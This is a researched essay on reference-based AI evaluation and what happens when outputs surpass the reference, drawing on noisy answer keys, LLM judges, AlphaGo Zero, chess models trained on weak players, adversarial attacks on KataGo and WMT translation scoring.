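# Reference-based evaluation when the goal is to surpass the reference

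## How a reference can become a ceiling

Reference-based evaluation measures an AI system by comparing its output with an existing answer, called the reference. The reference might be a professional's translation, the official solution to an exam question, or a specialist's reading of a scan. Developers like references because human grading is slow and expensive, while a stored answer costs almost nothing to reuse.

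Reference-based evaluation depends on the reference being better than the output it measures, a condition that hardly needed stating when systems were weak. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) split this condition into two assumptions for machine translation, that the human reference is correct and that it is better than the systems' output, and find that both now fail. The condition failed much earlier in spam filtering. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) noted in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users or outside reviewers had higher error rates than the best filters, even filters trained on the same kind of labels. Scoring against such labels will sometimes penalize a system for a correct answer.

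A reference can differ from the ground truth, which is what is actually correct. The two coincide for the sum 17 + 25, but for a scan, the reference is a doctor's opinion and the ground truth is whether the patient has the disease. Medicine has long worked with this gap. In an August 2026 review, *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues define a reference standard as the best available test for a condition and add that it is rarely perfectly accurate.

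### Four uses of a reference

An evaluator can use similarity scoring, which measures how closely an output resembles the reference. An output that improves on the reference has to differ from it, and that difference lowers its score.

The reference can also be an entry in an answer key, the stored list of answers used to mark each response right or wrong. If that entry is wrong, a system that gives the correct answer gets a zero for that question.

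In a head-to-head comparison, a judge sees the system's output and the reference side by side, ideally without knowing which is which, and picks the better one, so the system can beat the reference. If a competent judge prefers the system's output 70% of the time, that is evidence that the system has surpassed the reference.

Finally, the reference can be a baseline. A person and the system do the same task, the same method scores both, and the person's score sets the scale. If an expert solves 40 problems out of 100 and the system solves 60, the system scores 150% of the baseline, and it could score higher. But the scoring method must not be based on the expert's own answers. It has to be something like outcome scoring, which uses a result that exists independently of any reference, such as a won game, an event that happened or a proof that passes a checker.

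An output can't score higher for being better than the reference when the reference is a target or an answer key, but it can when the reference is an opponent or a baseline. The word "reference" slightly obscures this difference because it is used both where there is a ceiling and where there isn't. For example, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses "reference-based" for metrics that need a desired output, and also describes baselines as "reference points" for comparing systems.

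### Scoring by resemblance

Let f be a similarity metric, s the source (say, a German sentence), r the reference translation and c the candidate that the system produced. The ceiling is the inequality

f(s, r, c) ≤ f(s, r, r) for every candidate c.

No candidate scores higher than a copy of the reference r, because no text is more similar to r than r itself. An answer key is the extreme case, where the score f is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This limit does no harm if r is the only correct answer, since no other answer could be better. It matters when r contains mistakes or is one of many good answers. The resulting error in the score is called reference bias. A developer who tunes a system to maximise f steers it towards r, regardless of r's quality.

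The best-known similarity metric is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed in 2002 as an automated understudy for human judges of translation. It counts how many of the candidate's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. In the form that *BLEUBERI* (2025) sets out, with the usual equal weights,

BLEU = BP × exp[¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)],

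where pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-word runs that match. BP is a brevity penalty: it equals 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length / candidate length). A copy of the reference scores 1, the maximum.

BLEU can score a good translation below a wrong one. One example uses a German sentence from *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), with the reference translation "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover." The German word for a hangover also means a tomcat, and one candidate ends with "he has only one powerful cat." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, 7 of its 11 words match the reference, and its BLEU score is about 0.27. A free but accurate version, "He isn't sick, though, just badly hung over," scores zero because only one of its eight words matches and no two-word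 run does. A single sentence exaggerates the problem, since BLEU works best over a whole test set. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, report an earlier survey's advice not to use BLEU on single segments at all.

Adding references gives a system more ways to score well, because BLEU accepts a match with any of them, but it doesn't raise the maximum score. The gap between resemblance and quality has been known since at least 2008. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam cite a study from that year of programs that generate descriptions of objects, which found that how human-like the output was could be entirely unrelated to how well people did the task with its help.

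Learned metrics replace word-counting with a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings, and they handle paraphrase much better. Nothing in their construction prevents a candidate from scoring above the reference, and with some translation metrics this does happen. A reference-free metric, also called quality estimation in translation, computes its score from the source and the candidate alone. Removing the reference does not remove every ceiling. Deutsch and colleagues point out that such a metric amounts to a generation model, so the highest-scoring output is the one that model would produce.

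### A key that is wrong on one question in ten

Suppose the answer key to a yes/no test is wrong on 10% of the questions, and nobody knows which ones. Four models take the test.

| Model | Truly right | Right, and key right | Wrong, and key wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Copies the key | 90% | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Errors independent of the key's | 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
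| Shares half of the key's errors | 88% | 83% | 5% | 88% |

The score is the sum of the two middle columns, because when the model and the key are both wrong on a yes/no question, their answers match. The perfect model loses credit on the 10% of questions where the key is wrong, while the copier gets full marks. In the last two rows, a model that is right 88% of the time scores higher than one that is right 95% of the time.

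If the errors are independent, the damage is mild. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the formula for any imperfect marker:

q = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Here θ is the model's true accuracy, q is its observed score, s is the chance that a right answer is marked right, and α is the chance that a wrong answer is marked right. With this key s = 0.9 and α = 0.1, so q = 0.1 + 0.8θ. Every gap between models shrinks to four fifths of its true size, but their order stays the same. An evaluator who knows the key's error rate can also recover the true accuracy from the observed score, since (0.86 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 95%. The recovered figure is less precise, however. By the same paper's variance formula, it takes about four questions marked with this key to measure the 95% model as precisely as one correctly marked question would. Lam and Stork derived this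 kind of ratio much earlier, in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, also assuming that labeller and classifier err independently.

Correlated errors, mistakes that model and key tend to make on the same questions, break the correction. For the 88% model, a right answer gets its mark 94% of the time and a wrong one 42% of the time, because so many of its wrong answers coincide with the key's. Apply the independent-error formula to its score and the estimate is 97.5%, nearly ten points too high. In general, on yes/no questions,

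score = 1 − (key's error rate) − (model's error rate) + 2 × (share of questions both get wrong).

The last term reverses the ranking. The weaker model's true accuracy is 7 points lower, but it and the reference are both wrong on 5% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for the stronger model. That difference gives the weaker model a 9-point advantage, so it scores 2 points higher.

Independent errors in the answer key compress scores, and correlated errors can reverse rankings. Medical researchers know the second effect well. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when it is measured against an imperfect reference test whose results correlate with its own at 0.4 among the sick. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*,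 warn that an imperfect reference can bias the comparison between two tests as well as the estimate for each.

Errors in a reference key flip model rankings less often than the key's raw error rate suggests. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark that includes predicting how a program's running time grows, points out that a wrong label is wrong for every model. Treating the errors as independent across models overstates the uncertainty about the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3. Audits of image benchmarks partly support this. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that correcting labels changed accuracies more than rankings, though *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found significant changes in model rankings on the mislabelled images themselves.

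Those mislabelled items affect rankings more as systems improve. Two models that answer every correctly keyed question correctly can differ only on the mislabelled ones, where the model that is wrong more often scores higher. The labels in *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, are an estimated 97.1% accurate, so a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. Its best model scores 86.13%, so the faulty labels are not yet holding it back.

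### Judges and ratings

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, with or without a reference. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies a judge that compares a response with a reference as a reference-based metric, alongside BLEU. Such a judge can accept a paraphrase that BLEU would penalize, but if it treats the reference as the truth, it inherits the reference's mistakes.

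It may also add its own mistakes, which tend not to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. The researchers then used one model as the judge, with its answers as the key for the rest. This inflated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially models related to it, and underrated models that were better. These results show the pattern in the table above with real models, and they are why the paper recommends calibrating each pairing of model and judge against ground truth.

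Head-to-head comparisons give a judge room to prefer the system to the reference. To turn many such results into one scale, evaluators often use Elo ratings, which came from chess. The probability that player A beats player B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. Equal ratings mean an even chance, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The scale has no top. It does go blurry at the edges: against an opponent it always beats, a system's lead could be 800 points or 2,000, and only stronger opponents can settle which. And where a judge decides the winner, the rating measures what that judge prefers. A judge who cannot recognise the better answer restores the ceiling by another route.

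### Where the problem matters most

The problem bites hardest in self-improvement, in the supervision of strong models by weak ones, and in work beyond expert level.

In self-improvement, a model learns from its own answers or grades, so the reference shares the model's blind spots almost by definition. *SIMIT* (2026), a method for training models that read images and text on examples they generate themselves, makes the same distinction for training that the yes/no test makes for scoring. Label noise that is independent of the input leaves the best solution unchanged up to substantial rates, but noise that falls on the model's existing errors reinforces them.

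When a weak model supervises a strong one, the labels come from a model known to be worse. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the task without learning the mistakes, and the spam filters that outperformed their own training labels suggest this can happen. But scoring the strong model against the weak labels can't show whether it has done so, because a perfect copy of the supervisor would get 100%, more than a model that had surpassed the supervisor.

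Beyond expert level, nobody can write a reference good enough to serve as a target or an answer key. A similar problem arises in medicine when a new test may be better than the accepted one. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, propose examining the cases where the two tests disagree and using a "fair umpire", a third test that may be imperfect but must not favour either side. The patient's later outcome, including the response to treatment, can also serve as the umpire. For multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each specialist only whether the option in their own field is correct. A "no" rules out one option without identifying the right one, but enough of these partial labels still give an unbiased estimate of a model's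 accuracy.

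## Go: the network that predicted human moves less well and played better

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Researchers can score a Go program by similarity (how often it picks the move an expert picked in the same position) or by outcome (how often it wins). In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind scored two networks both ways, and the one that matched expert moves less often won more games.

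DeepMind's first strong program, AlphaGo, first learned to imitate human play from thousands of amateur and professional games (DeepMind, 2017), then improved by playing against itself. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Silver (2016) already treated imitation as a first stage, followed by self-play to train the network towards "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy."

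A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, left out the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and the rules of the game. For each position, its network outputs a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. A tree search uses these to explore 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds and produces new probabilities π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. The program plays on from π until the game ends with a winner z, recorded as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

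loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights.

The middle term is a form of similarity scoring that uses the program's own search as the reference. This doesn't set a fixed limit on the network's performance, because improving the network also improves the search, which stays ahead of it.

### Two scores, two rankings

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design for three days on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They tested both networks, and a larger self-play network that trained for 40 days, on a separate collection of professional games.

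| Network | Picks the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professional moves more accurately, by about five percentage points. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero, the self-play program, was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0 in a match.

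The paper shows the human-trained player's Elo rating only as a line on a graph, but it gives figures for the main programs. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training. AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but started from human games, was rated 4,858. The versions that beat Lee Sedol and Fan Hui were rated 3,739 and 3,144. AlphaGo Zero also beat Master by 89 games to 11.

These ratings measure a network and its search together, while the prediction scores measure the network alone. Search makes a large difference to the rating, and without it the 40-day network was rated only 3,055. But search doesn't explain the reversal, because the human-trained network also played with search.

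A more tightly controlled side experiment produced a second reversal. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. The older AlphaGo used separate networks to choose moves and predict the winner. Merging them slightly reduced accuracy at predicting professional moves but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. Switching to a newer type of network improved both. Move prediction therefore carries some information about strength, but a developer who used it to choose between designs would have rejected one of the two big improvements.

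### What counts as a mistake

Move matching counts any move that differs from the professional's as an error, even if it is better. AlphaGo Zero's play in the corners of the board, where professionals have standard sequences called joseki, illustrates the problem. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played a sequence that is common among professionals. Later it switched to a previously unknown variation. In a position where the professional played the standard sequence, the weak move and the new variation would both count as errors, so the program would score highest at the middle stage.

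The overall percentages have the same flaw. The three-day self-play network chose a different move from the professionals in 51.0% of positions and the human-trained one in 45.7%, but these figures don't distinguish improvements from blunders or equally good moves. They also weight every position equally, so a program that matched 99 moves out of 100 and lost half the board on the other would score 99% and probably lose the game.

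Professional games also record who won, which doesn't depend on the quality of any single move. The self-play network predicted winners better than the human-trained network, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. Treating every game as a coin toss would give 0.25. This evidence is weaker than the match results because the human-trained network was trained with only a hundredth of the usual weight on winner prediction, to avoid overfitting, and because a sentence in the manuscript's main text contradicts the table by stating that this network predicted winners better.

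### Learning from weak players and beating them

Training on human moves might impose a ceiling, just as scoring against them might. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess. They trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, set to three levels.

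The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, so they outplayed everyone they had learned from. They did this only at a low sampling temperature. At temperature 1, a model picks each move with its learned probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature 1 can't be enough in their idealised setting. A model that perfectly imitates k players, each supplying an equal share of the data, has learned the average of their behaviour. Its expected result is therefore the average of theirs:

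R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the best player's R.

A low temperature turns this average into a majority vote. Suppose players find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread evenly over six different mistakes. At temperature 1, the model also plays the best move 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, it plays the best move every time, because each mistake gets only 10% of the votes. But if all the players who go wrong make the same mistake, that mistake gets 60% of the votes and the model makes it every time. The vote only helps when the players' errors are diverse. Correlated errors cause the same kind of problem in an answer key.

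This may be why the third model failed to outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. The moves in the 1500 data were less varied in positions that recur often, which fits this explanation, though three datasets are too few to confirm it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) tested the condition more directly, using simulated experts whose factual errors were independent by design. A model trained on data from 100 experts, each right about a fifth of the time, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

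Similarity scoring would largely hide such a gain. In the position with six different mistakes, the low-temperature model plays perfectly but matches a randomly chosen player's move only 40% of the time. Every mismatch is a case where it played better than the human. The temperature-1 model would match 22% of the time, so the score would rank the two models correctly but would not show that one of them had surpassed the players.

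Move matching works much better when the reference is stronger than the player. Zhang and colleagues also compared the 1000 model's moves with Stockfish's top move and found that lowering the temperature raised agreement from 22.6% to 29.6%. The lower temperature also raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about two percentage points on average, mostly through large gains in a few positions.

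Zhang and colleagues call the result "just denoising of errors" and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. A majority vote can only choose a move that some of the voters already play. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences came instead from training that rewarded winning.

### Who the opponents were

A rating depends on the pool of opponents. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 comes from games against other programs. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias." A program that trains against itself learns to beat players like itself, and some of that skill may not carry over to other opponents.

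Elo ratings predict results well within a pool of similar programs. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies an 87% win rate in their games, and it won 89%. The ratings predict results much less well against an opponent of a different kind.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learned by self-play. They trained it only to beat fixed versions of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million steps per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

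The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

A 97.3% win rate puts the adversary about 620 Elo points above KataGo. But KataGo ranks above professionals, professionals above amateurs, and amateurs above the adversary, so no set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The adversary's rating would be very high in a pool of KataGo versions and very low in a pool of amateurs.

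An earlier adversary exploited the scoring rules instead. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too soon. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the rules KataGo trained on, a few stray enemy stones could cancel KataGo's points for a large territory. Blocking premature passes stopped this attack completely.

The ring attack has been much harder to stop. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against an updated network, but after further training the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 steps. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others, and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

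| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network type (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason; the other adversaries all used variants of the ring. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and more search made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won 4% at 4,096. Against the December 2023 network, one ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The newest network tested was from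 May 2024, and the KataGo project has since released others, including a strong one in March 2026.

Since changing the network type didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges, because its opponent chooses moves the same way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose more of these weaknesses but would take more compute.

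Games against humans are a check from outside the pool, though top programs are now so strong that the human needs a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that at 20 seconds per move KataGo is around two stones stronger than the best human. A Go expert on Wang's team, who had learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

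## Machine translation after the human reference stopped being the best

Translation has no objective result like a win in a game, so someone has to judge how well one sentence renders another. The best evidence on how machines now compare with professional translators comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Companies and research groups enter systems that all translate the same texts. For some language pairs, experts then mark the errors in every translation, including the human reference.

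The experts score translations using MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major error 5, while a passage that isn't a translation at all adds 25, so a lower score is better. Kim and colleagues collected the results for 2022 to 2024 in their REBEAL paper. The scores below are averages per segment, typically a sentence or a paragraph.

| Year and language pair | Rank of the human reference | Its error score | Best system's error score |
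|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German (two references) | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| 2023 English–German | 1st of 13 | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 4.86 | 2.10 |
| 2024 English–German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 |
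| 2024 English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The largest gap in 2024, 0.43 points for English–Spanish, amounts to about one extra minor error in every two or three segments.

The language pairs changed from year to year, which weakens the comparison. Only English–German appears in all three years, and its better reference ranked first in the first two and sixth in the third. A reference can also rank low more because it is poor than because the machine translations are good. The 2023 Chinese–English reference had more than twice the error score of the best system, a year before the general change. The Japanese–Chinese gap of 0.13 points is small enough that another set of texts might have reversed it.

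### Accuracy and fluency

The grading method also affects the result. For English–Russian, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) used a quicker method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators highlight the errors, label each one minor or major, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, asked 13 professional translators to grade 497 segments from that test again, covering the human reference and the seven machine systems with the highest WMT ratings. The translators rated each error's severity from 1 to 5 and gave separate scores for accuracy (keeping the meaning) and fluency (reading naturally). They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translation of a segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators, and found about seven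 times as many errors.

On these segments, WMT's annotators had given the reference 89.1 and the best machine 90.5, with no significant difference among seven of the eight competitors, including the reference. The professional translators' ratings separated the competitors much more clearly.

| | Accuracy | Fluency | Average of the two | Total error severity (lower is better) | MQM-style error score (lower is better) |
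|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 | 12.15 | 9.38 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 | 11.25 | 8.21 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 | 12.56 | 9.27 |

Two machine systems were more accurate than the human reference, but none was as fluent. Overall, the reference ranks first, second or third depending on how one combines the same translators' marks. It ranks third under MQM because MQM weights a major error five times as heavily as a minor one, and errors of meaning tend to be severe. They averaged 3.9 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for errors of form.

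All the 2024 results in the first table use MQM, so part of the reference's low ranking may come from a method that gives most weight to what machines now do best. The weighting can't explain the change since 2022, though, because Kim and colleagues applied the same weights to every year.

Popov and colleagues' study of their method, RATE, covers one language direction, one reference and systems from 2024. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among the eight evaluated but did not come first on any measure. The study also can't fully separate the effects of the new method and better annotators. A second group, native Russian speakers who weren't required to have translation experience, used the ESA method and took 2.5 minutes per translation. They found five times as many errors as WMT's annotators had, so who does the grading and how long they spend on it seem to matter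 at least as much as the grading method.

In 2025 WMT moved to harder texts by deliberately selecting difficult passages. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*) evaluated 60 systems and ran human evaluations for half of the 30 language pairs, and the scores still clustered near the top. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) calculated that the best-rated translation of each paragraph averaged 94 out of 100 in seven of these pairs, and 99 for English–Chinese. Picking the best of many systems for each paragraph overstates how well any single system performs, but it also shows that the scale has little room left to score a better translation higher.

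### A correction that lets a translation beat its reference

Noh, Oh and Jung (2024), in *Beyond Reference*, proposed an add-on that removes the ceiling from similarity metrics. Their model, ResuMe, reads the source s, the reference r and the candidate translation c. It outputs a number between −1 and 1, which should be positive if the candidate is better than the reference and negative if it is worse. The new score is

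f(s, r, c) + λ × ResuMe(s, r, c),

where f is any existing metric and λ sets the weight of the correction, 0.2 in the main experiments. A large enough correction can lift a candidate above f(s, r, r), the score of the reference itself.

Training such a model normally requires human ratings of how much better or worse each translation is than its reference. Nobody had collected such ratings, so Noh and colleagues derived them from ordinary quality ratings of WMT systems from 2017 to 2020. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and gave every reference a 1. In one example, people rated a Czech translation of "What is your view of the match?" at 0.892, so the target for ResuMe is 0.892 − 1 = −0.108.

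With these targets alone, the model would never learn to output a positive number. Noh and colleagues therefore used every pair a second time, with the human translation as the candidate and the machine translation as the reference. The target then becomes 1 − 0.892 = +0.108.

One test used machine translations that experts had corrected, with the uncorrected versions as the references. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the uncorrected one. COMET, a widely used learned metric, did so in 1% of cases, BLEURT in 2%, BERTScore in 3%, UniTE in 7% and ResuMe in 59%.

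One example is a Russian saying about a cat that loves milk but has too short a snout to reach it. The machine translation contained the phrase "but the fish is short." When this faulty translation is used as the reference, its own BERTScore is 0.997, while the corrected translation's is 0.965. ResuMe adds 0.134 to the corrected translation's score, raising it to 1.099.

The low figures for the other metrics are almost inevitable because the worse text in this test is identical to the reference. ResuMe's 59% is a big improvement on them, but picking one of the two texts at random would get 50%, and COMET-QE, a version of COMET that doesn't use a reference, got 54%. On ordinary WMT data, ResuMe helped weak metrics most. It raised BLEU's average segment-level correlation with expert ratings in 2022 from 0.117 to 0.232, and COMET's from 0.312 to 0.326.

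The weak point is the assumption that every reference deserves a perfect score. Noh and colleagues defend this assumption for their training data, which predates translations by recent language models, but say it should be re-examined for later years.

The assumption could also teach the model to tell human writing from machine writing without learning much about quality, because the human text is never the worse one in the training pairs. The model would then mark down exactly those machine translations that are better than a human's. The correction test can't rule this out, because both of its texts began as machine translations. A few results are evidence against it. In one German example, the reference omits the words "in Bangladesh", GPT-4's translation includes them, and ResuMe gives GPT-4 a positive correction. Adding ResuMe to BLEU also moved GPT-3 above the top English–Chinese system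 of 2022, which agrees with an earlier human evaluation.

### What metrics do with a faulty reference

Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of the reference segments in the WMT data contain at least one marked error. Kim and colleagues tested which reference faults affect a metric's scores. They took good references for 705 segments translated from English into each of German, Chinese and Korean, damaged them in seven ways, and scored the same translations against the clean and damaged versions.

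The main measure is the violation rate, the share of segments in which the translation scores higher against the damaged reference. It applies to the five of the study's eight metrics that use a reference. The table shows three of those five: chrF, which counts matching character sequences, and two recent learned metrics.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
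| Typos and scrambled words | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Words left in the source language | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Whole segment in a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| A neighbouring segment instead of the right one | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| A neighbouring segment added at the end | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| A statement negated, or a negation removed | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced by other names | 98% | 27% | 23% |

Learned metrics have trouble telling languages apart. On MetricX-24's 25-point scale, replacing the reference with an unrelated sentence in the right language moved the score by 7.1 points, while replacing it with a translation into the wrong language moved it by only 0.8. Kim and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the multilingual models these metrics run on.

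The violation rate measures whether a metric reacts to a fault in the reference, so a metric can have a low rate and still give a good translation a bad score. When the reference was in the wrong language, chrF had a perfect violation rate of zero because the translations lost 40 points on average, even though they hadn't changed. For judging the quality of the translations, the small movement in MetricX-24's scores is the better result.

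Damaged references also changed the order of systems. Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems, or 36 pairs. When names were replaced, chrF reversed the order of six to eight pairs, depending on the language, and MetricX-24 reversed one to three. When references were in the wrong language, chrF reversed at most one pair, while the two learned metrics reversed three or four. The other five kinds of damage reversed at most two pairs.

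### How could a wrong name raise a score?

In the last row of the table, chrF scores rose in 98% of segments, by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale. This is odd because a translation with the right name should match a reference with the wrong name less well, so its score should fall. Kim and colleagues conclude that metrics can reward this error.

The arithmetic makes that hard to accept. Putting the German references into another language lowered the translations' scores by 52.6 points on average, so they must have averaged at least 52.6 against the clean references. The name swap raised scores by 32.8 points. If the segments that contain names are typical, the translations scored above 85 against the references with swapped names. A near copy would score roughly that much, but changing a name can't turn a reference into a near copy of someone else's translation. The same calculation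 gives more than 80 for Chinese and Korean.

According to the paper's appendix, GPT-5.5 chose the new names, but its prompt contained only a list of names and asked only for replacements, so it had no sentence to rewrite. Yet in the one printed example of a name swap, the whole sentence differs from the clean reference. The English source, which contains no name, says that a device runs for about four hours on a full charge. The clean German reference begins "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist" ("when it is charged"), while the damaged one reads "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden."

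That looks like another translation, "Voll aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden" ("fully charged, it lasts about 4 hours"), in which the name-finding software mistook the first word for a name and a common surname replaced it. If the swaps were generally made in a different translation, one resembling the machine output under test, that would explain the 43 points. It would also explain why chrF rose by 49 points in the segments with the fewest names and by only 33 in those with the most. An ordinary name swap should have the smallest effect in the segments with the fewest names, because it changes the least there.

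One example doesn't prove this explanation, and another of the paper's experiments fits it poorly. When Kim and colleagues gave a translation model damaged references as a guide, swapped names barely changed its output, while every other kind of damage changed it a lot. This suggests that the sentences with swapped names were otherwise the same. Until someone compares the benchmark's texts, the finding that wrong names raise scores is unreliable, and so are the ranking changes that come from it.

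Kim and colleagues also ran a test on naturally occurring errors. WMT had two human references for English–German in 2024, so they treated one as a translation and scored it against the other. They kept the 288 segments in which the translation had no marked errors. The reference was also clean in 73 of these and flawed in the other 215. chrF's correlation with expert ratings was 0.14 in the clean group and −0.16 in the flawed one, which they interpreted as chrF starting to favour segments with a wrong reference.

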